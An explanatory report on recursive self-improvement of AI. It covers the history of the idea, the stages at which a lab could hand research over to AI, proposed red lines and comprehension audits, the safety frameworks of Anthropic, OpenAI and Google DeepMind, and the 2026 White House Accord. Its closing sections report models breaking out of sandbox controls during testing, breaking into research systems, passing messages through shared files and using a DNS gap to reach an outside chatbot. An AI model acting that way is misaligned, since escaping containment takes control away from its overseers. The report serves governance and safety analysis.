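# Recursive Self-Improvement of AI: When It Could Begin and Who Would Decide

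## What recursive self-improvement is and why its start is a question of governance

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which each generation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems improves the work that produces the next, better generation. In the extreme case, full RSI, an AI system designs and trains its successor without human direction, and that successor does the same. No company has reached full RSI. But the frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable models (including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), already leave much of their programming to AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published accounts of their progress towards RSI.

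Recursive self-improvement differs from ordinary technical progress because an AI that is better at AI research can help build its successor, whereas a better battery does little to help engineers design the next one. Gains in AI capability can therefore produce further gains. If each gain led to a large enough further gain, capability would rise quickly and keep accelerating. People in the field call this an intelligence explosion, and many of them doubt that it would happen.

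### Help, automated research and full RSI

People use "self-improving AI" to describe very different situations. The mildest is AI that helps human researchers. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that scientists already reported being two or three times more productive with AI. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" but conceded that it was not the same as a system updating its own code autonomously.

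Automated AI research goes further, with AI doing most of the engineering and experiments while people choose the questions and judge the answers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes this as where the company is probably heading. It reports that AI there already writes code faster than people can review it, so review delays the rest of the work. In full RSI, AI also takes over choosing the questions and judging the answers. The pace would then depend on compute (the computing power available to train models, run them and do experiments) and on how efficiently the systems learned to use it. Human staff would mostly check and oversee what Anthropic calls a "virtual lab".

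Real milestones fall between these cases. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. The intern is an advanced form of help. The 2028 system would take over choosing the questions, the main job that automated research leaves to people, but it would still involve some human input and so fall short of full RSI.

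The technical literature uses terms even more loosely. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers for *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and found terms like "self-refine" and "self-evolve" applied to everything from a chatbot that corrects its own draft to software that conducts AI research. They sort the work partly by who checks the improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews every change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a test suite scores the changes, and people audit the results and control deployment. In a closed loop, nobody reviews anything. Nearly all the papers study systems that improve against a fixed outside standard, with people still auditing. This is somewhat reassuring about published research but much less so about the labs, since, as Chen and colleagues concede, outsiders see only what the labs choose to publish. A lab could also move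 from auditing to a closed loop without any new invention, simply by no longer checking the results.

### From Good's machine to the labs' own statements

The argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called it "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He wanted it built early because he thought human survival depended on it.

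In the early 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, later of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described how the idea might be engineered. He used the term "seed AI" for a program designed from the outset to understand and modify itself. The program need not be clever at first, because it would begin by improving small parts of itself against clear measures its programmers supplied, and would take on larger parts as its abilities grew.

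Whether such a process runs away depends on how much intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. Fermi's pile ran at *k* = 1.0006 and its neutron level doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for him to watch it and shut it down after 28 minutes. It grew this slowly only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons were released late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach the same *k* on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

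Yudkowsky sketched three matching futures for AI. In the first, effort *w* buys an improvement of only log(*w*), so reinvesting the improvement yields log(*w* + log(*w*)), which is barely more, and the process fizzles. In the second, with a *k* of about 1, AI adds gradually to the growth of the world economy and people have some time to react. In the third, with a *k* well above 1, a single system that can rewrite its software or obtain more hardware improves itself faster than anyone can follow. Fermi had calculated in advance which layer of bricks would make his pile critical, but Yudkowsky wrote that nobody could do the equivalent calculation for AI because nobody understood well enough how hard it is to improve a thinking system.

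The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a wide public with the book *Superintelligence* in 2014. In the account of its fourth chapter by Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom models the process with one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how strongly the problem resists that effort. At a point Bostrom calls "crossover", most of the effort starts to come from the system itself. From then on, optimization power grows with the system's own ability, and progress accelerates unless recalcitrance grows as well. Bostrom thought that going from human-level AI to something far beyond it would probably take between minutes and years, though he did not rule out decades.

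Grace was not convinced, and her example shows that a useful tool can still be far from crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05 per cent of its time, so its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times sooner. Feedback on that scale hardly matters. It starts to matter when the tool does most of what the staff do. Brundage (2015) recorded two further doubts in *Taking superintelligence seriously*. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills with no single place to improve them all, so one project could not outrun the rest of the world. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suspected that growing complexity might limit machines, perhaps in the same way it limits human minds.

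All this was speculation about machines that did not exist, but by 2026 the labs were applying the vocabulary to their own products. When OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February, it said that the model had helped to build itself. It added that many of its researchers and engineers found their job fundamentally different from two months before (quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, 2026). On 6 September it published two documents on recursive self-improvement (RSI), and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) remarked that it was apparently "RSI day at OpenAI". Scepticism has grown along with the publicity. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that many observers point to the gap between agents that carry out engineers' requests and agents that manage the whole endeavour. One of the doubters is Miles Brundage, whose 2015 review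 had urged readers to take Bostrom seriously. He now describes himself as "not that RSI pilled" compared with some colleagues.

### How a lab makes a frontier model

Anthropic divides the work of building a model into engineering (writing the code, setting up the machines and overseeing the training) and research (deciding what to try and interpreting the results). Every stage involves both kinds of work.

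Researchers begin with ideas, such as a different design for the neural network, a better mix of training data, or a cheaper way to train. Most ideas fail, so researchers test them on small models first and keep the ones that seem likely to work at full size. Pretraining, the largest single computation, comes next. The network has a vast number of adjustable values, called weights. The training program has the network repeatedly predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing and code, and adjusts the weights slightly after each error. A large run can occupy many thousands of chips for weeks or months.

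Pretraining produces a model that contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. The lab trains it further on examples of good answers and on tasks, such as programming problems, that software or another model can score, reinforcing whatever led to high scores. Much of the work of alignment, making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, happens at this stage. Testers then measure the model's capabilities, including dangerous ones, and look for bad behaviour. Some labs also write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the model is safe enough for a given use.

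After that, or sometimes before testing is complete, the lab's own staff start working with the model. This internal use can precede public release by weeks or longer. Anthropic's chart of its engineers' output marks the date staff got access to its model Claude Mythos Preview separately from the release date.

An AI system could take over work at any of these stages. It could propose ideas, write and run the small experiments, repair a training run that crashes at night, invent the practice tasks and grade them, or test the finished model. Internal use can turn the sequence into a loop, even without customers, because developers may first use a new model to work on the next one.

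### Who takes the decision

In a late 2025 interview with the Guardian, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, presented closing this loop as a choice. Landymore reports in *Anthropic's Chief Scientist Says We're Rapidly Approaching the Moment That Could Doom Us All* that Kaplan expected humanity to have to choose by 2030, and perhaps as soon as 2027, whether to let AI systems train themselves, which he described as the "ultimate risk", or hold back. He called it possibly the biggest decision there is, and the scariest, because once no person is involved, people may lose control of the systems or not even know what the systems are doing. His test for going ahead was whether the AIs are good for humanity, meaning that they are helpful and harmless and would let people keep agency over their lives.

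Landymore was wary of these claims, noting that predictions of doom can serve as advertising for an AI company and that prominent researchers such as Yann LeCun do not expect language models to become so powerful. Kaplan acknowledged that progress might stall, though he did not expect it to. The dates are one insider's forecast, but his framing raises the question of who would decide, which does not depend on them. He described a decision for humanity, but humanity has no procedure for making it. By default the managers of a lab would make it, perhaps in small steps that each looked like an ordinary choice about staffing or tools.

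The usual tools of regulation are poorly suited to RSI. Most rules for AI models, with some exceptions, apply when a model is released, which makes sense for a product that does harm once customers use it. RSI would happen earlier, during internal use at a few companies whose work rivals and regulators cannot see. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* quotes OpenAI as saying that disclosing particular risks and incidents is "necessary, but not sufficient", and that the public also needs to understand how the most capable systems drive research inside the labs. Lawmaking may also be too slow. If two months can change what a researcher's job consists of, a statute that takes a year or two to pass may be out of date by the time it does. International agreements are slower still, and Anthropic points out that the regimes for verifying arms control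 took decades to build.

Those who want RSI to go ahead expect large benefits from it. Altman wrote of doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month. Anthropic expects the skills that automate AI research to carry over to the rest of science, leading to advances such as better-run drug trials and capable robots. It also thinks that sufficiently capable and well-aligned models might solve alignment problems that people have been unable to solve. But it expects many of these benefits to reach daily life slowly, since learning what a drug does over decades of use takes decades, however intelligent the AI.

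The central fear is loss of control. Today's models occasionally behave in ways their developers did not intend, and Anthropic warns that such faults could compound as each model builds the next, becoming more frequent and harder to understand. Greater intelligence would not necessarily correct them. Bostrom argued, in Brundage's summary, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, and that a wide range of goals give a system reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. Even without a loss of control, a government or company could use such systems to watch whole populations or manipulate people individually.

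There are four competing views on who should decide. Some say the labs should, because only they know their systems well enough. They would be guided by their safety frameworks, the published rules in which a lab ties levels of capability to required safeguards. Others want governments to impose pacing, which keeps capability research below its maximum speed without stopping it. For instance, a government could require a waiting period before a new, stronger model may help to improve later ones. A third group wants the law to prohibit RSI, so that no lab or official has the power to start it. A fourth group doubts that there is any single moment to decide on, because automation builds up month by month. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), for example, predicts that the labs' effective workforces will grow from thousands to hundreds of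 thousands, most of them AI.

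## The points inside a lab at which it could start

Recursive self-improvement could begin at any of six points in a lab's work, depending on how much of the improvement loop AI must run for the process to count as recursive. The earliest is when staff start using a new model for their research, and the latest is when a model's successor takes over its work without a human approving the change. In an invented example of how one point leads to the next, a lab has just trained Model 7, which programs better than anything its staff have used.

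### Six steps with one model

The lab's researchers start using Model 7. To them it is a software upgrade from Model 6, but the lab's best model is now helping to build the next one. Management can authorise this without asking anyone outside the lab. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), an internal group recommends safeguards for deployment, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and release. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A lab can withdraw access to a model in minutes, but it keeps whatever its staff have built with it.

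Within weeks Model 7 is writing more code than the engineers can read. A team leader changes a setting so that small edits enter the shared codebase without human review if they pass the tests and a second copy of Model 7 approves them. This is reasonable, since Anthropic calculated that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that its engineers missed and that caused past incidents on claude.ai. But people gradually stop knowing what the code does. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Engineers can undo any single change by restoring an earlier version, but undoing months of changes is much harder because later changes depend on earlier ones. If a flaw in the code affects a trained model, the lab may never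 detect the effect, and removing it means retraining the model.

The engineers now spend their days deciding what Model 7 should try next, and its suggestions are often better than theirs. A research manager lets a group of agents, copies of the model that work for hours on their own, choose the experiments towards a goal the team has set. Anthropic tried this on a small scale in April 2026, when its agents designed every experiment in a safety project, although people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The staff can easily stop the agents, but they may be out of practice when they take the work back. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well and on average were not significantly faster. The effect on experienced researchers could be smaller.

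Soon the agents have more promising experiments than the lab has chips to run. A weekly meeting of team leaders divides up the computing time, but it is slow and leaves chips idle. The head of infrastructure lets Model 7 schedule the jobs, first overnight and then all the time. Because compute is scarce, the scheduler largely determines which research happens, though the staff see it as just better scheduling software. Teams no longer have to persuade a colleague that a project deserves the chips. Management can restore the old quotas in a day, and it would probably know what was going on, since Bodkin and colleagues expect labs to keep track of any project that uses a lot of compute.

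By now Model 7 has found a better training method, tested it on small models and written the code for a full run to produce Model 8. It requests the chips, and the lab lets it start the run. Senior leaders would normally approve something this expensive. But if agents have chosen the design, the data and the tests, the leaders are approving little more than a budget, and they could delegate that too by giving the agents a standing allowance. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for successful attempts. It concedes that this documentation cannot easily be as rigorous as that for aviation or nuclear power. A lab can stop a run and delete the result, losing only money and time, as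 long as the model has stayed contained during training and nobody has put it to use.

In one scenario, a lab's engineers set their tools to use whichever internal model scores best, because switching by hand is tedious. Months later, Model 8 beats Model 7 on every test, and the research agents automatically start running on Model 8. People approved the rule, but nobody approved this replacement. If Model 8 then trains Model 9 and is replaced by it under the same rule, the lab has reached full RSI. It has also broken the principle that an AI system must not copy or upgrade itself without explicit human approval and participation, which Chinese and Western scientists endorsed at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing in 2024. The lab can return to Model 7 if it has kept a copy and someone notices a problem in time, but AI now does most of the checking.

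Each of these decisions saves time, and the people best placed to object are those whose work gets easier. A lab could still have a human sign off on every step. Bodkin and colleagues argue that approval is meaningless when the person giving it does not understand the work, and by that standard the lab lost control of the process well before Model 8 existed. Someone who worries mainly about speed might date the start later, to when agents began choosing experiments and people no longer slowed the research.

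### Feedback through software and through chips

All six steps improve software that runs on chips the lab already has. Forethought, a research group in Oxford, distinguishes this software feedback loop from two that involve hardware. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, data and tools, and the improved AI then finds more. In the chip-design loop, AI designs better chips, which allow more AI to work on the next design. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots help build more of the factories and equipment that make chips.

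The loops run at very different speeds. A lab can start using a better program within hours, whereas a new chip design usually takes many months to reach data centres and a new factory takes years. Hardware also involves chip designers, manufacturers and their suppliers, any of whom could cause delay. A single company can complete the software loop internally, so the question of who decides is most pressing for that loop. The software loop still depends partly on hardware. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* lists the computing power needed for experiments and the need to retrain models from scratch among the possible bottlenecks, along with diminishing returns to new ideas, but does not present any of them as decisive.

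### Marking a point on the scale

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes legislation with a speed limit to prevent full RSI. In a passage that Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Amodei complains that people often treat RSI as all or nothing when it is "a broad spectrum of activities". At one end are things AI companies have done for years, such as using models to make the arithmetic on their chips more efficient or to write code that filters data. At the other end is full RSI, which he thinks would be dangerous for any company to attempt. He wants a principled way to draw a line between the two.

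He suggests a waiting period for any model with "significantly greater capabilities". For Model 7, the wait would come at the first step, before the researchers start using it. Checking whether a lab has waited the required number of days is easy, but the rule also depends on deciding which models are significantly better, which is harder.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Lifland belongs, defines its milestones by what AI can do. Its superhuman AI researcher matches the best humans at AI research and so can fully automate it. Its top-expert-dominating AI can automate nearly all white-collar work. These milestones are definite enough to predict, but they are poor markers of when recursive self-improvement starts. A lab could take all six steps with a model that was only good enough to make slow or clumsy progress. It could also have a superhuman AI researcher and still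 leave people to choose the experiments and approve each new model. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) points out that, on some definitions, an intelligence explosion could start well before full automation, because AI would already be speeding up the research considerably.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, divides the work into more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for problems, and rates from 0 to 5 how far AI has taken over each. At 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves the output. At 5, it needs little or no human involvement. This scale can show gradual change that a single milestone would miss. But Epoch AI acknowledges that its ratings are subjective and that it is hard to know which tasks AI must take over to set off an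 explosion. Some may not matter. For example, AI systems might not need to write memos to each other. Future systems might also make progress in ways that look nothing like today's research.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking oversight as well, by comparing how much the work needs with how much it gets. In one proposed test, a lab would direct an AI system to sabotage experiments to see whether the usual safeguards catch the sabotage. Bodkin and colleagues object that none of these measures comes with a value at which anyone has to act. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on their own automation, but neither has proposed a level at which those figures would trigger limits.

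### What 25 researchers thought of red lines

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. They found seven through papers on the subject, eight through workshops at two major machine-learning conferences, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Of the 25, seven worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, nine were at universities, and five worked at non-profits or other companies.

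According to the study, 20 of the 25 people interviewed called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Bodkin and colleagues, reading a chart in the same study, count only 14 who ranked it as a serious or primary risk. In 18 interviews, people worried that it would make every other AI risk worse, and in 17 they worried that regulation, institutions and human understanding would fall behind. Only two people clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, though academics doubted explosive growth more than lab staff did.

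These numbers do not show what AI researchers in general believe, because the sample was small, was not random, and favoured people who had already thought about the subject. A single author devised the categories for the answers, and Claude sorted the transcripts for the charts. The participants' reasons are more useful, especially on red lines, which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if anyone crosses them.

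Participants disagreed about whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems. One was that, as a forecasting researcher put it, "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk that prompted it. A phrase like "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger but doesn't specify anything to measure, while an easily measured benchmark score may have little to do with the danger.

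OpenAI's framework shows how hard it is to avoid both faults. One version of its highest threshold for self-improvement is met when a generational advance, such as from its model o1 to o3, takes a fifth as long as equivalent progress did in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. An online essay, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that OpenAI defines neither a generational advance nor "several months". The threshold would also come late. OpenAI's example of the faster pace is four weeks per generation, so if "several months" meant three, a lab would have built about three new generations before crossing the threshold.

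The essay proposes that labs halt when a model's time horizon passes two months. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, defines the time horizon as the length of task, judged by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. This rule is much more concrete, but applying it would require far longer tests. Two months is about 330 working hours, and when METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, it could say only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours, which was close to the most its tests could measure. Epoch AI adds that the existing tests leave out much of what researchers do, such as coordinating five projects at once without a clear criterion for success. A model could therefore pass two months on the test and still be poor at running a research programme.

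Participants also worried about enforcement. A researcher at a frontier lab thought verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". Self-improvement is hard even to define, since compilers, which translate code into instructions for a chip, already optimise other software. Some participants thought enforcement would require an unjustifiable amount of surveillance.

They also worried that a red line could be drawn too early and block useful work, or too late to be useful. One lab researcher expected that AI might automate AI research and that this would turn out to be "not that big of a deal", in which case a ban would only have done harm. A former lab researcher was more favourable and called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A lab in a hurry would at least find it difficult to reinterpret a crude rule that everyone can read.

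Almost all the participants favoured transparency, such as a requirement that labs report how far they have automated their research and how they use models internally. This would help whoever has to decide, and nobody would need to predict years ahead which capability will matter. But a regulator who learns that agents now allocate a lab's compute still has to decide whether to object.

### Whether anyone can write a usable trigger

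The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, is trying to define thresholds anyway. It began the project in August 2026 with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and an initial grant of $875,000. The announcement, *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), acknowledges that nobody has agreed which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. On its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* page, the institute promises "actionable risk thresholds" and procedures for responding when a system reaches them. But it expects RSI to arrive through many compounding improvements, with no single breakthrough, which makes one threshold for everything implausible. Several would work better, with a low one for closer monitoring, where a false alarm does little harm, and a much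 higher one for a pause.

Bodkin and colleagues would test the people instead of the model. In their comprehension audits, an independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as a change to the training method, and calls in the staff responsible at short notice to explain it without help from AI. As a group, they must thoroughly understand its design and what the code does, but they need not explain why the finished model behaves as it does, since nobody in the field can fully do that. If they fail, the lab must pause that research and any release that depends on it until they can explain it. Repeated failures bring wider restrictions.

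Such an audit would have caught Model 7's lab soon after engineers stopped reading the code, however capable the model was. No lab has tried one yet. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits. If one piece of research in ten would fail, 22 audits would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.9^22). They estimate that the pilot would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, which is very little for a frontier lab. Keeping the auditors independent would be harder, because auditors who rely on a lab for access or income have a reason to pass it.

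A usable trigger seems possible if it depends on an event rather than a measure of ability. Giving staff a new model, starting a full training run and switching the research agents to a successor all happen at a definite time, which a lab's records could show. Engineers, however, gradually read less code and leave more choices to agents, so audits would suit those changes better. Event-based triggers would also go off for harmless models, which is acceptable if they lead to a review or a short delay but much harder to defend if they lead to a ban.

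Labs could also try to avoid such a trigger by improving a model in many small updates, none of which counted as a new model. Lifland's estimate of how much time a waiting period would gain assumes that the rule applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls a generous assumption. Anthropic writes that, besides a trigger, a credible pause must specify what would lift it and who would adjudicate. In the story of Model 7, everyone who could have adjudicated worked for the lab.

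## The case for letting the labs decide

Some people think the labs' own staff are the right judges. President Trump told reporters in September 2026 that AI firms should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). His AI adviser, David Sacks, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

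### Knowledge, speed and bad rules

Much of the case rests on what the labs know. Whoever decides whether research agents may choose their own experiments needs to know how the model behaves on long tasks, what the monitoring misses and how much of the code people still understand. A regulator would have to get nearly all of this information from the lab, and would get it late.

Labs can also act faster than regulators. OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, whereas a regulator would normally need evidence and a legal basis first. A lab also bears some of the consequences of its mistakes. When OpenAI's models got onto the internet during testing and training in 2026, the company lost weeks of work on its most capable systems.

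Amodei's more ambitious argument, which he calls the "Race to the Top", is that a lab that behaves responsibly attracts good staff, and rivals copy its behaviour to compete for them. When recruits join Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks people underestimate this effect because it is decentralised, but he now believes it is not enough and wants legislation too.

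Rules written too early could also put the wrong definition into law. Anthropic has changed its own threshold for automated AI research at least three times since the start of 2025. In April 2026 it had to clarify wording it had published only five weeks earlier, because readers could not tell whether "doubling the rate of progress" meant progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers, which are very different thresholds. A company can correct such a mistake in weeks, but if Congress had enacted that wording, the courts might have had to decide what it meant.

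Sacks also called Amodei's November plan for legislation regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that are supposed to control them, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He had accused Anthropic of much the same thing in October 2025. The largest labs can easily afford risk assessments and outside testing, but a start-up may not be able to. A safety law could therefore protect the leading companies from competition, even if its sponsors didn't intend it to. The Trump administration also argued at first that a hands-off policy would help the United States beat China, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

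The worry about regulatory capture is reasonable, but it is a poor argument for letting the labs decide, because incumbents have even more influence over rules they write themselves. A statute can also exempt small companies. In its own policy, Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work.

### What the safety frameworks require

For now, letting the labs decide means relying on their safety frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets a threshold for automated AI research that can be met in either of two ways. Anthropic's models can become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five, or AI capabilities can improve at double the normal pace.

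For the second test, Anthropic must observe or expect a doubling in the pace of progress, compared with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, the effective scale of training grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the pace, it would grow 9 × 9 = 81 times in a year.

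On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a stock-market filing that it had met this threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on how fast it was progressing overall and on the abilities it expected later models to have, not on its observations of current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom.

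Reaching the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down. The company plans to do ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also promises systematic alignment assessments and an outside review of its risk reports. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company has already completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards, in October 2026, almost three months ahead of schedule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's commitment at this threshold, whatever its rivals do, is to pursue the relevant goals in its published roadmap. Anthropic calls these public goals, "not hard commitments".

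Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether the risks are acceptable. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to elect a majority of the directors and whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The board and the trust must approve the decision only when it depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to the risk from other companies' models. In other cases, if the directors objected, they would have to use their ordinary powers, such as dismissing the chief executive.

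OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two levels. A model reaches "High" if it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces the sustained fivefold speed-up described earlier. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model. At Critical, it also requires them during development, and it must halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. This is a much stronger promise to stop than Anthropic's, though it applies very late. The company's leaders make these decisions with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board can reverse them. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so these terms may not last.

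The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. A model reaches the lower level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the higher level when it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Each level calls for tighter security around the model's weights. Google also extended its safety-case reviews, which it already carried out before public releases, to large-scale internal use of such models.

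| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | AI could replace all its researchers and research engineers, or progress doubles, largely through automation | High: AI equals a mid-career engineer assisting every researcher. Critical: superhuman research agent, or sustained fivefold speed-up | AI has substantially accelerated progress; at the higher level, AI can replace any Google AI research team |
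| What follows | Security research, logging, alignment assessments, outside review | High: safeguards before deployment. Critical: halt until safeguards are adequate | Tighter security; safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| Who signs off | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Internal Google governance bodies |
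| Who can overrule them | Board and trust must approve in one special case | Board | No outside body |
| Notable change | 2026: stopped promising safeguards regardless of what rivals do | 2025: allowed itself to adjust safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them | 2025: extended safety cases to internal use |

In all three companies, the people who sign off are also responsible for the company's commercial success, or work for people who are. Outsiders can advise or criticise but can't refuse permission.

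### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a joint promise by the companies. Its name uses the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia.

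The text is about a page long. As Mascellino summarises it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during training as well as deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from breaking into computer systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
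3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board hears from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on what they find.

This resembles how banks manage financial risk, and it would give a safety team somewhere to take its concerns if management ignored them. But an auditor only checks whether controls work as intended and has no say over the company's goals. Mascellino's summary includes no limit on how much research AI may do and no level of capability at which a company must stop, so a lab could satisfy all four layers and still automate its research as fast as it liked.

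The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu reports that he compared it to a constitution. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was already considering this. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

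### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI twice stopped work on its most advanced models in 2026, which is a better test of self-restraint. The first pause followed a serious failure in July. During an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got around the controls that kept them off the internet, then broke into part of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A research model that OpenAI had not planned to release was mainly responsible. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a detailed account in Japanese, agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged messages by writing files to an internal service that stored software components. They reached the internet through the same service.

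On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest model intended for release, and that it was holding back its largest planned training run. Besides the break-in, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that the company also moved resources into safety. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the new safeguards raised computing costs during development by 20 per cent.

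The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October. During a training task that involved searching for information, an agent found a gap in the system that translates internet names into addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to look into it three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job. It then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models while it investigated, and added two independent layers of blocking.

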